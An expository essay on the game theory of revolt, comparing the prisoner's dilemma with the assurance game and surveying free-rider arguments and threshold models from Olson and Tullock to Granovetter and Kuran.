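# Whether Revolt Is a Prisoner's Dilemma or an Assurance Game

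## The two games and how to tell them apart

A successful revolt changes life for a whole population, but prison, injury and death fall mostly on the people who took part. Scholars disagree about how this affects someone who wants the government to fall and must decide whether to join a revolt. Some think she is mainly tempted to let others take the risk. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1971, in line with Mancur Olson's 1965 work, that revolting is costly and one person's effect on the outcome is negligible, so we should not expect revolutions to happen (as summarized in Shadmehr 2019, *Protest Puzzles*). Others think she would gladly take part if she could count on others to join her, and stays home because she can't.

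Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard model for each view. In the prisoner's dilemma, each person is tempted to leave the danger to others. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each person is willing to revolt if enough others join. The two can look the same from outside, because in either game people may detest their ruler and do nothing. But a ruler can rely on self-interest to keep people home in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the assurance game he has to keep them unsure whether others will join.

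### Two people, two tables

Suppose Anna and Ben must each decide whether to join a revolt without knowing the other's decision. Each number below represents how good an outcome is for one person, and accounts for danger, liberty and everything else that person cares about. Anna's number comes first.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | Ben joins | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Anna joins | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
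| Anna stays home | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The assurance game:

| | Ben joins | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Anna joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Anna stays home | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna does better by staying home whatever Ben does. If he joins, she gets 4 at home and 3 in the street; if he stays home, she gets 1 at home and 0 in the street. Ben faces the same payoffs, so both stay home and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had joined. The game is named after a story about two arrested robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each a deal that makes confessing the better choice whatever his partner does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both keep silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised the game and had two colleagues play it a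 hundred times in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about the prisoners.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both people stay home. The assurance game has two in which each person makes a definite choice. Both joining is an equilibrium because Anna prefers joining if Ben joins (4 against 3). Both staying home is also an equilibrium, because she prefers staying home if he does (1 against 0), but it leaves them both worse off than if both joined.

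The two tables differ only in the order of their two highest numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person would rather others succeed without her than help them succeed, while in the assurance game she would rather help. The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper about how much a society should save. He called the many-person prisoner's dilemma the isolation paradox and contrasted it with an "assurance problem". Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* that the two differ only in what a player prefers when everyone else cooperates.

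The two games are easy to confuse. McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found over 3,000 law review articles that mention the prisoner's dilemma and 121 that mention the assurance game or stag hunt, and he thinks this imbalance leads lawyers to see prisoner's dilemmas where there are none. A bank run is an assurance game, because a depositor has no reason to withdraw her money unless she expects others to withdraw theirs, yet several articles call it a prisoner's dilemma. Some scholars even misstate the prisoners' story, writing that both would go free if both kept silent. Silence would then be the best reply to silence, which would make the story an assurance game.

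### Where the numbers could come from

The payoffs in the first table follow if each person starts with 1, the value of life under the present ruler, and each person who joins brings about changes worth 3 to both people but loses 4 herself. A lone joiner then ends with 0 and the person at home with 4. If both join, each has 1 + 6 − 4 = 3. Anna always loses more by joining than she gains from her own contribution.

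For the second table, suppose that one joiner brings about changes worth only 2 to each person, that two joiners together bring about changes worth 6 to each, and that each joiner gives up 3 by joining. The lone joiner again ends with 0, the person at home with 3, and two joiners with 4 each. The second person's effort adds twice as much as the first person's, which is more than she gives up by joining. *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* describes this as a general way for a Prisoner's Dilemma to become an Assurance Game. The more a result depends on several people acting together, the less a partial effort yields, until people would rather join and share the full result than stay home and benefit from someone else's partial effort. Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, gives the example of two people who share a vegetable patch. One person weeding alone can't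 keep up with the weeds and gets too small a crop to justify the work, while two people weeding get a good one.

### How sure Anna has to be

Let *p* be the chance, in Anna's judgement, that Ben will join. In the assurance game, joining is worth 4*p* to her on average, because she gets 4 if he comes and 0 if he does not. Staying home is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Joining is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* ≥ ½. She joins if she thinks it at least as likely as not that he will. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and by convention she joins.)

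For the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for joining and 1 + 3*p* for staying home. Staying home is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so Anna stays home however confident she is that Ben will join, and she can decide this without knowing what Ben wants.

The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs and does not hold for all assurance games. If *a* is what Anna loses by joining alone rather than staying home as well (here 1 − 0), and *b* is what she gains by sharing a success rather than watching it (here 4 − 3), she joins when *p* is at least *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the usual stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can hunt hares alone and be sure of 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. There *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, so a hunter goes after the stag when the chance that the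 partner will do the same is at least three in four. Someone who knows nothing about the partner and treats both choices as equally likely will hunt hare.

Taylor thought the assurance game was not much of an obstacle, because both players prefer joining together and so neither will expect the other to stay home. McAdams grants that a common interest might make the good outcome easy to reach, but points out that cooperating is risky because it may bring nothing, while the safe choice guarantees something. McAdams's argument is the better one in the case of revolt.

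Taylor's step from shared preference to shared expectation requires something close to common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's ranking of the outcomes, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. People rarely know this much about one another when their government punishes talk of revolt.

### From two people to a population

The fall of a hated ruler is a collective good, which benefits everyone in a group if somebody produces it, including those who did nothing. A free rider leaves others to produce the good and still enjoys it. In a prisoner's dilemma with many people, each does better by staying home however many others join the revolt, yet all would be better off if all joined. In Taylor's many-person assurance game, each prefers to join if at least a certain number of others do, and otherwise prefers to stay home. That number, or the corresponding share of the population,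 is the person's joining threshold. Sen's version is the strictest, because each player wants to cooperate only if everyone else does. If ten people must all join, and each wants even odds that the other nine will, each must think every other person about 93 percent likely to join, assuming they decide independently.

The explanation just given for the assurance ranking is also weaker for large groups. Anna's effort can triple what Ben would achieve alone, but one marcher among a million adds almost nothing to the result, however much a full turnout achieves. Hammond argues that in large populations generally, one person hardly changes the share who cooperate, so defecting may well remain the better choice unless the payoff from cooperating itself jumps once everyone cooperates. Safety in a crowd does not provide that jump, because it only reduces the danger of joining, and even a small danger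 is a reason to stay home. For a large revolt to be an assurance game, people who take part in a success must get something that those at home miss. This could be a selective incentive, such as a reward for taking part or a penalty for staying home, or it could be pride or loyalty to friends who are going. A modest private benefit of this kind is enough if joining becomes safer as the crowd grows, because the benefit then outweighs the danger once the crowd is large.

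Economists call actions strategic complements if expecting more people to act makes each person more willing to act, and strategic substitutes if it makes each person less willing. The actions are complements in the assurance game because Anna's gain from joining is 2*p* − 1, which rises from −1 to +1 as *p*, the probability she assigns to Ben joining, rises from 0 to 1. In the plain prisoner's dilemma they are neither, because her gain is −1 whatever she expects Ben to do.

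### Free riding without a prisoner's dilemma

Substitutes appear when a good needs a certain number of contributors and no more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example about voting that carries over to revolt. Suppose 13 of 25 people must rise for the revolt to succeed. The success threshold, *q*, is the share of the population that must take part, here 52 percent. Each person most prefers a success she did not join, then a success she joined, then a failure she sat out, and finally a failure she joined. The prisoner's dilemma has the same order of preference, but here staying home is not always best. If exactly 12 others join, she is pivotal and prefers to join, because doing so turns a failure into a success.

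This game has an equilibrium in which everybody stays home and others in which exactly 13 people are in the street. None of the 13 wants to leave, because the revolt would then fail, and none of the other 12 wants to join, because it already succeeds without them. The 12 are free riding, but the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

When she is unsure how many others will join, her willingness to join rises and then falls as she thinks each of them more likely to do so. Suppose that success is worth ten times the cost of joining, so that she joins if her chance of being pivotal exceeds one in ten. She is pivotal if exactly 12 of the other 24 join. If each joins independently with a chance of 50 percent, her chance of being pivotal is about 16 percent, and she joins. If each joins with a chance of 30 percent, her chance of being pivotal is about 2 percent, and she stays home because the revolt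 will probably fail with or without her. At 70 percent it is also about 2 percent, but she stays home because the others can probably succeed without her. In a large population with little information, the chance of being pivotal may be too small for anyone to join, whatever their estimate, and the game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Beyond the success threshold, her position resembles the chicken game, in which each player would rather someone else did the job but will do it if nobody else does. Taylor's example is a pair of farmers whose fields depend on the same dykes. Either could do all the repairs alone, and would do so rather than lose the crop, but each would prefer to leave the work to the neighbour, so each has a reason to make himself unavailable first. Anna's prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken if the two lowest numbers are swapped, so that a lone joiner gets 1 and two people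 at home get 0. If the two highest numbers are swapped as well, joining is better whatever Ben does, and *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* calls the result the privileged game.

| Game | Anna's gain from joining if Ben stays home | Anna's gain from joining if Ben joins | Effect of growing surer that Ben will join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −1 | None: she stays home |
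| Assurance game | −1 | +1 | More willing |
| Chicken game | +1 | −1 | Less willing |
| Privileged game | +1 | +1 | None: she joins |

People in the same population need not all be in the same game. Taylor works through a pair in which one player has prisoner's dilemma preferences and the other has chicken preferences. A more troubling pair for revolt is Anna, who has prisoner's dilemma preferences, and Ben, who has assurance game preferences. Anna stays home. If Ben knows how she ranks the outcomes, he stays home too, though he would have joined a partner he could rely on. An observer who sees both of them at home could easily mistake Ben for a free rider like Anna.

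Preferences can also change as events unfold. *Trapped in Dilemma?* (2011) models revolution as a many-person prisoner's dilemma that can become a coordination problem if someone is willing to move first.

### Observations that would separate the games

If nobody protests, the game could be any in the table except the privileged one. A better test is to tell people that more of their neighbours intend to join than they had thought, and see what they do. In an assurance game, some of the people whose threshold for joining is now met will join. In a plain prisoner's dilemma, the news should change nobody's decision, including that of people who were already going out of duty or for the excitement. In chicken, some who had planned to go will leave it to the others. Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues ran this test on students in Hong Kong in *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or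 Substitutes?* and found that the news made them less likely to protest.

A fall of that kind counts against a simple assurance game, but it fits both chicken and a revolt that people believe has already passed its success threshold. It can even fit a prisoner's dilemma if each further participant adds less to the result than the one before. The advantage of staying home then grows with the crowd and may outweigh a sense of duty that had been just strong enough to bring people out. A rise in turnout is ambiguous too, as the 25 rebels show, because people may come because they like to share in a success or because the news has made them think they could be pivotal.

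Asking people whether they would still join if the revolt were certain to succeed without them gets closer to the difference between the two tables. Anna would stay home and take her 4 if her preferences were those of the prisoner's dilemma or chicken, but she would go if they were those of the assurance game. Asking whether she would act if nobody else did then separates chicken, where she would, from the prisoner's dilemma, where she would not. The question about certain success has to specify that joining is still just as dangerous, because someone who arrives after the palace guard has fled risks almost nothing. People also risk nothing by promising to march, so what they say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do when the police are still in the street.

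## 1965–1996: revolution as a free-rider problem, and the first replies

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest do not necessarily act together to further it, as one person would further her own. Many social scientists in the early 1960s had assumed that they do. A member of a large group gets the collective good whether or not she helps to provide it, and her contribution makes no noticeable difference to whether the group gets it. She therefore does better by leaving others to provide it, even if everyone in the group wants the good and agrees on how to obtain it. Olson made an exception for small groups, and for large ones that can force their members to contribute or offer them a selective incentive.

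Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied this reasoning to revolt. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simplified version of his calculation. The revolt may be bound to win without Anna, bound to lose even with her, or so evenly balanced that her joining decides the outcome. In the first two cases, joining only exposes her to the risk of injury or punishment. Her expected gain from joining is therefore *dV* − *C*, where *V* is what success is worth to her, *d* is the chance that her joining decides the outcome, and *C* is the harm she can expect from injury or punishment.

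Suppose that a new government would be worth $1 million to Anna, that the risk of joining the revolt is as bad for her as losing $1,000, and that there is one chance in 100,000 that her joining decides whether the revolt succeeds. Joining then brings her $10 on average and costs her $1,000, so she stays home. The chance that the revolt succeeds without her does not affect her choice, because she would benefit from that success whether or not she joined. Yet if everyone joined and the revolt succeeded, each person would be $999,000 better off. This is a many-person prisoner's dilemma as long as *d*, her chance of deciding the outcome, stays negligible however many others join, and joining brings her nothing else that depends on how many others join.

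If the ruler becomes so much worse that Anna values his fall at $2 million, joining brings her $20 and she still stays home. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, considers this the most robust result of Tullock's work: we cannot tell how likely people are to revolt from how badly they live. A private reward of $990 would exactly cover Anna's loss. If the rebels can pay it only after a victory, and victory has a 50% chance, they have to promise her $1,980.

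Tullock concluded that most successful revolts would be coups. An army commander might have one chance in twenty of deciding the outcome, which makes joining worth $50,000 to him, not counting the value of the ministry he hopes to run. But Apolte points out that Tullock's account of coups also depends on what people expect of one another, since even a powerful official is dangerous only if others follow him. So even on Tullock's account, the plotters may be in something close to an assurance game.

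### The argument against Marx

Karl Marx expected workers to overthrow capitalism because they would see that they stood to gain. Critics such as the sociologist C. Wright Mills took most people's political apathy as evidence that they calculate their interests less than Marx supposed. Olson thought calculation would produce this apathy. A worker who would benefit from a workers' government has no reason to risk his life for one, because he will get the benefit anyway if others establish it. The same applies to a factory owner who wants a government friendly to owners. Olson added that small groups of conspirators had carried out the revolutions made in Marx's name, at times when governments were weak, and that the theory behind them came from Lenin and Trotsky.

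The philosopher Allen Buchanan developed the point in *Revolutionary Motivation and Rationality* (1979). He granted Marx that all workers would gain from revolution but argued that each still has no reason to take part, so one can explain why they stay home without assuming they are ignorant or deceived. Bertram and Carling (2016) observe in *Zabrnięcie w rewolucję* (Polish for "stumbling into revolution") that this was especially awkward for the analytical Marxists, who wanted to restate Marx's theory in terms of rational choice.

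Buchanan also made the bolder claim that a worker who cared about the whole class, not just himself, would reach the same decision, because his contribution has practically no chance of being the one that matters. Tullock and the philosopher Gregory Kavka said much the same. Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, replies that someone who cares about everyone has to multiply the tiny chance of being pivotal by the benefit to millions of people, which they failed to do.

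Tännsjö is right about this, at least when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose Anna lives among ten million people who each value the ruler's fall at $1 million, and she has no idea how many will join, so every number from none to all of the others seems equally likely to her. Whatever number the revolt needs, her chance of being pivotal is one in ten million. Joining costs her $1,000, and its expected value is ten cents to her and $1 million to the whole population. The value to the population does not depend on its size, because a larger population makes her less likely to be pivotal but gives proportionally more people something to gain. The calculation fails if she is nearly certain that the revolt will be crushed, since her chance of being pivotal may then be far smaller.

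The free-rider argument therefore holds only if people are fairly selfish. But dropping that assumption doesn't by itself produce an assurance game, because a person who wants to benefit everyone has no reason to join if she is sure the revolt will succeed without her.

### Wanting to do one's part

Anna and Ben's prisoner's dilemma shows the same thing on a small scale. They get 3 each if both join and 1 each if neither does. If only one joins, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Suppose Anna values each unit of Ben's payoff at a fraction *w* of a unit of her own. If Ben joins, she prefers to join when 3 + 3*w* > 4. If he stays home, she prefers to join when 4*w* > 1 + *w*. Both conditions simplify to *w* > ⅓, so her choice doesn't depend on his at any value of *w*. She stays home when *w* is below ⅓. When it is above ⅓ she joins, which makes this a privileged game for her.

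The game becomes an assurance game only if her concern for Ben depends on what he does. Suppose she would be ashamed to stay home while he took the risk, and that the shame is as bad as losing 2. Staying home while Ben joins is now worth 2 to her, less than the 3 she gets by going with him. If he stays home, she has nothing to be ashamed of and still prefers 1 at home to 0 alone in the street. She joins if she thinks he is at least as likely to join as to stay home.

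Sen had described preferences of this kind in 1967. He concluded that people in a prisoner's dilemma have to be forced to cooperate even when they know that everyone else will, while people with assurance preferences only need to know that others will. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, one of the analytical Marxists, used the idea to explain solidarity among workers, which he thought of as altruism on condition that others are altruistic too. Erik Olin Wright's lecture notes *Rationality, Solidarity and Class Struggle* (2008) describe the puzzle Elster was trying to solve, which is why people throughout history have made large sacrifices in class struggles when each could have left the sacrifice to someone else.

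In Elster's account, workers who see one another every day come to care about one another, which changes how they rank the outcomes. They also learn what the others are like, which lets them count on one another. Both changes are necessary. If Ben would be ashamed to desert Anna but she does not know it, she may stay home because she fears he will, and he may stay home for the same reason.

### Meeting again

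Taylor kept Olson's assumption that people are selfish, but asked what would happen if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Suppose Anna and Ben face the prisoner's dilemma every month, each time choosing whether to join a protest rather than a final uprising. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they value a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if they are impatient or think there may be no next month.

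Suppose Anna and Ben each join in the first month and then do whatever the other did the month before. If Anna instead stays home for good, she gets 4 rather than 3 this month, a gain of 1. From next month Ben stays home too, so she gets 1 rather than 3 and loses 2 every month. Those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so she has no reason to stay home for good if 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ ⅓. She could also stay home for one month and then rejoin, spending a month alone in the street before Ben comes back. She would gain 1 now and lose 3 next month, so she won't do this if 1 ≤ 3δ, which again gives δ ≥ ⅓.

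Cooperation between selfish people can thus be an equilibrium in the repeated game, but never protesting is still one too. If Ben will stay home every month whatever happens, Anna can do no better than stay home as well, however patient she is. Taking turns is another equilibrium if δ is at least ⅓, with one of them protesting each month and both giving up for good if either misses a turn. Each then averages about 2 a month, which is more than they get from never protesting but less than from always protesting together.

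The effect of repetition is easier to see if they choose once, at the start, between conditional cooperation and always staying home. With δ at ½, the total payoffs over all the months are as follows.

| | Ben cooperates conditionally | Ben always stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates conditionally | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Anna always stays home | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each month taken alone is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice of how to behave over the whole series is an assurance game, because Anna's choice depends on what she expects from Ben. She cooperates if she thinks the probability that he is a conditional cooperator is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This threshold is one half here, where δ = ½, and falls to one quarter at δ = ⅔. At δ = ⅓, she would have to be certain that he is a conditional cooperator.

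This model fits uprisings poorly. If people expect the next battle to settle everything, they expect no later month in which to punish a deserter. If the chance of another round is one in three, even someone who values next month at 90 percent of this one has a discount factor of only 0.3, which is too low to sustain cooperation. Conditional cooperation also requires people to notice who stayed home, which is very hard in a crowd of a million.

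Repetition is more plausible among neighbours who share land, work and debts for decades and can refuse one another help long after a revolt. According to Nazmi Tolga Tuncer, Taylor later argued that rational choice could explain revolutions even if the sociologist Theda Skocpol was right that they were caused by the structure of society and that no mass movement had deliberately made one. Peasant communities mattered to his argument because their members had dealt with one another for so long.

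### Goods that come in steps

The philosopher Jean Hampton objected to treating every free-rider problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods* (1987), she pointed out that some goods come in steps. A bridge, for example, is useless until it is finished, and after that it needs no more builders. The revolt that needs 13 people out of 25 is a good of this kind. People have to settle who the 13 will be, and all 25 would rather be left out. Hampton regarded this as a coordination problem, though one in which people's interests conflict.

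This affects the smallest number in Tullock's calculation. Suppose that five telephone engineers could cut the army's communications if they all acted, and that this would give an otherwise hopeless revolt an even chance of success. An engineer who trusts the other four to act has one chance in two of deciding the outcome. With the same $1 million at stake, acting is worth $500,000 to her, so she would accept much more danger than Anna. If she doubts any of the four, acting is worth much less. Each engineer is therefore more willing to act the more she expects the others to.

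The example works because the engineers know how many people the job takes and who those people are. People in a crowded square know neither, so Buchanan's objection that any one contribution is very unlikely to fall exactly at the threshold still applies to them. Tännsjö suggests that Anna could be pivotal for her small group, the group for its region, and the region for the country. But those chances have to be multiplied. If they are one in ten, one in a hundred and one in ten, she has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, and her expected selfish gain is $100 against a cost of $1,000. A threshold therefore takes revolt out of the prisoner's dilemma only for people in special positions, and for everyone else something has to be added to the payoffs.

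In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (1996), the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn used two dimensions to relate Hampton's kind of change to others. The first is how much the collective good is worth compared with the cost of contributing. The second is the shape of the production function, meaning how much of the good each number of contributors produces. The table below applies the idea to Anna and Ben. It gives values relative to both staying home, and joining always costs 4.

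| Worth to each if both join | Worth to each if only one joins | Anna's gain from joining if Ben stays home | Anna's gain from joining if Ben joins | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | −1 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 1 | −3 | +1 | Assurance game |
| 6 | 5 | +1 | −3 | Chicken game |
| 10 | 5 | +1 | +1 | Privileged game |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | Altruist's dilemma |

The first three rows differ only in how much one person can achieve alone. The game is assurance when a lone protester achieves little, as with the vegetable patch, and chicken when a lone protester achieves nearly everything. In the fourth row, the good is so valuable that each person gains more from their own contribution than the effort it takes. In the fifth, the good is worth less than the two people's combined effort. Selfish people rightly don't contribute, but people who act only for each other's sake both do, and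 both end up worse off. Heckathorn's example is a family whose members spent too much on Christmas presents for one another until they drew names from a hat and bought one present each.

A movement may start in the second row, when a handful of people can do almost nothing, and move to the third when it is strong enough to win without some of its supporters. At first, if most members believe that few will take part, few will. Later, members may agree that somebody should give way or do the work but fight over who. Heckathorn gives the example of purists who accuse pragmatists of selling out, while the pragmatists accuse the purists of leading the movement to ruin.

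The map also shows a drawback of moving from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game in this way. A lone protester loses 1 in the first row and 3 in the second, so going first risks a larger loss. Anna is now willing to join Ben, but only if she thinks there is at least a three-in-four chance that he will come.

### Having been there

The political scientist Dennis Chong studied the campaign against racial segregation in the United States, a movement in which people did take part. In *Collective Action and the Civil Rights Movement* (1991), he argued that many participants were in an assurance game. They belonged to churches, colleges and neighbourhoods where others knew whether they had taken part, and they wanted to be well regarded there. They also valued having helped a campaign succeed. Neither motive gave them much reason to join a campaign that was going to fail, since people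 seldom blame their friends for staying out of one that has no chance.

The original prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if we add a benefit of 2 for taking part in a success and assume that success requires both people. Joining Ben is then worth 5 to Anna, while staying home when he goes is still worth 4. If Ben stays home, going alone is still worth 0 to her and staying home is worth 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the benefit is pride, a good reputation or a plot of land that the rebels have promised after victory. So if the rebels provide Tullock's own selective incentive only when they win, whether joining is worthwhile depends on what others will do. A benefit that people get at once, such as company or excitement, does not have this effect.

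Scholars have disputed since the 1980s whether such additions answer the free-rider argument or abandon it. Edward Muller and Karl-Dieter Opp explained rebellion partly by how much people wanted the collective good itself, and George Klosko objected that this was no longer a rational-choice explanation. Muller and Opp defended and elaborated their assumptions in a reply published with his criticism (Klosko, Muller and Opp 1987). Olson had been wary of such motives from the start. According to Courtois and colleagues, he thought social pressure works only in groups small enough for people to meet face to face, and he set moral motives aside because they are hard to measure.

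Buchanan himself later gave moral motives a large role. Buchanan (2024), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, treats free riding and lack of assurance as separate obstacles and argues that a shared ideology can overcome both. Some people are so committed that they never weigh the costs and benefits of revolt, or weigh them and join anyway, and they don't wait for others either. Someone who knows that many of her neighbours share her convictions also has more reason to expect them to join.

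Olson's point still holds that a selfish person in a large population has no sufficient reason to risk prison for the collective good alone, and Chong's explanation concedes this by giving her another reason. But it does not follow that revolt is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are supposed to include everything a person cares about, including pride and shame as well as prison, and whether pride and shame are large enough to change the game is a question of fact. Inferring that a marcher felt pride merely because she marched explains nothing. Chong's version is better because it implies that people will turn out for campaigns they expect to win and stay away from those they expect to lose, and that people whom nobody knows will be less reliable than members of a congregation.

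### Who goes first

Somebody still has to act first in an assurance game, and the same is true when selective incentives are offered. Elster objected that rewards and penalties require an organisation to hand them out, and that founding one is burdensome and dangerous, so people would rather leave it to others. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox.

The best-known study of selective incentives in a revolution is Samuel Popkin's 1979 book on Vietnamese peasants. Popkin asked why two provinces rebelled against French rule in 1930–31, when a worse famine at the turn of the century had killed thirty thousand people there without widespread protest. He answered that by 1930 the area had more than three hundred Communists who could organise people. Religious and political groups like theirs won peasants over by offering help only to those who joined, such as representation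 in court against a landlord. This supports Tullock's view that misery alone does not produce revolt. But Popkin does not explain how these groups overcame free riding among their own first members.

Chong supposed that a core of zealots and moralists would take part regardless and show others that the movement could succeed. Courtois and colleagues complain that he offers no evidence that moral commitment motivated them. The political scientist Douglas Van Belle proposes instead that leaders are rewarded with prestige and later with power. That may be true of some, but Lenin seems not to have been counting on office when he told an audience in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution.

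People can also make it less dangerous to go first. In *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, the economist Peter Leeson describes how eighteenth-century merchant sailors organised mutinies. A sailor who proposed a mutiny risked hanging as its ringleader, so the men signed their names in a circle to hide who had signed first. Each man could also see how many of his shipmates had committed themselves. The method suited crews that were small enough to fit their names on one sheet of paper and whose members all knew each other.

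## 1978–2011: models in which people join once enough others do

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, supposed that each person in a crowd joins once enough others have, much as a sailor could count the signatures on a round robin before adding his own. The number of others a person needs to see join first is that person's threshold. Thresholds differ because some people get more out of joining or fear arrest less. Joining also becomes safer as the crowd grows, since the police are less likely to catch any one person.

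### One changed threshold

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins because one person is rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins because two are, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

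If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker.

In general, if a share *r* of the crowd is rioting now, everyone whose threshold is *r* or less will be rioting a moment later. These people make up a share *F*(*r*) of the crowd. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which in the second crowd happens at 1 percent.

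Large jumps can also happen when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. No more than about six people riot when the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just above that. A wider spread gives more people thresholds near zero, and just above 12.2 there are enough of them to draw in the large group with thresholds near the average.

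Chance also affects how many people join. Suppose a city's thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. So about half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, even though everyone would riot in a crowd of 100 whose thresholds exactly matched the city's distribution.

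Friendships within a crowd can also affect who joins. Suppose Anna will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people present are rioting. Twenty of the 100 are her friends, and 15 of those friends have joined. If she gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, she sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins.

### Opposition that nobody can see

In Granovetter's model, rioters can see one another, but he noted that people sometimes hide what they have decided. Enough people may then have acted to satisfy many thresholds without anyone knowing it. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this kind of concealment. He argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. It makes a government look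 unshakeable when a small, accidental growth in the visible opposition could bring it down.

People also dislike hiding their views. Kuran told the magazine Persuasion that how much this bothers them varies with the person and the situation. A person's threshold is then the size of opposition at which hiding her views becomes worse for her than the danger of being honest. It falls if she comes to hate the government more or fear the police less.

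Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), after the growth of the Leipzig demonstrations in 1989 had made such models popular. He used a society of ten people whose thresholds are percentages of the population. The table shows two versions of this society, each before and after a bad experience with the government lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10.

| Society | Thresholds, in percent | Open opponents |
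|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| A, after | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| B, before | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| B, after | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

In society A, the lone dissident is 10 percent of the population, which is now enough for the second person to join. Two opponents are enough for the third to join, and the opposition grows until only the person with a threshold of 100 still supports the government. In society B, the third person joins only at 30 percent, so the opposition stops at two people.

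Before the bad experience, the two societies look the same. Each has one open dissident and nine apparent supporters of the government, and neither the ruler nor the supporters can tell which society they live in. A secret ballot might reveal that nine people out of ten want the ruler gone, but it would not reveal how many others each of them needs to see in the street before joining.

After a revolution, people voice grievances they had hidden, which makes it look inevitable. Kuran's account explains well why revolutions surprise everyone, but it is hard to test because it fits forty years of quiet as well as a sudden collapse. Lustick and Miodownik, in *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, used computer simulations to look for conditions that make such cascades more or less likely. A simulation can show that Kuran's mechanism works for people with given thresholds, but researchers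 still have to find out what thresholds real people have.

### Whether a threshold explains anything

If Anna joins after 30 others have, we can say her threshold was 30, but that only restates when she joined. Granovetter admitted that inferring thresholds from the order in which people act is tautological, but he thought it could be a useful beginning. If thresholds correlate with age, education or occupation, we can use those traits to predict what people will do elsewhere.

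David Dozier tested a threshold model in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He worked out how thresholds varied with the women's characteristics in 18 of the villages and used the result to predict what happened in the other five. The model predicted far better than ordinary statistical methods, sometimes almost perfectly, when the characteristics accounted for more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they accounted for less than half. Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions, so they may not have been causes.

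A threshold also doesn't show why a person has it. Granovetter gives the example of boys who stole cars together although most of them didn't particularly want to. Once some had gone along, any boy who refused would have looked like a coward. The boys had low thresholds, but they didn't have a shared goal that they would pursue once they were sure of one another. The same list of thresholds could describe a population that wants liberty or a gang whose members would all rather not take part.

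Thresholds cannot settle whether revolt is a prisoner's dilemma, because a crowd in a plain prisoner's dilemma has them too. Granovetter assigns a threshold of 100 percent to anyone who would never join. His model also allows each person's decision to change only once as the crowd grows, from staying home to joining, so it excludes people who would join a medium-sized crowd but leave the job to others once it was large. Each of the 25 citizens who need 13 rebels would break this rule, because she wants to join only if exactly 12 others do.

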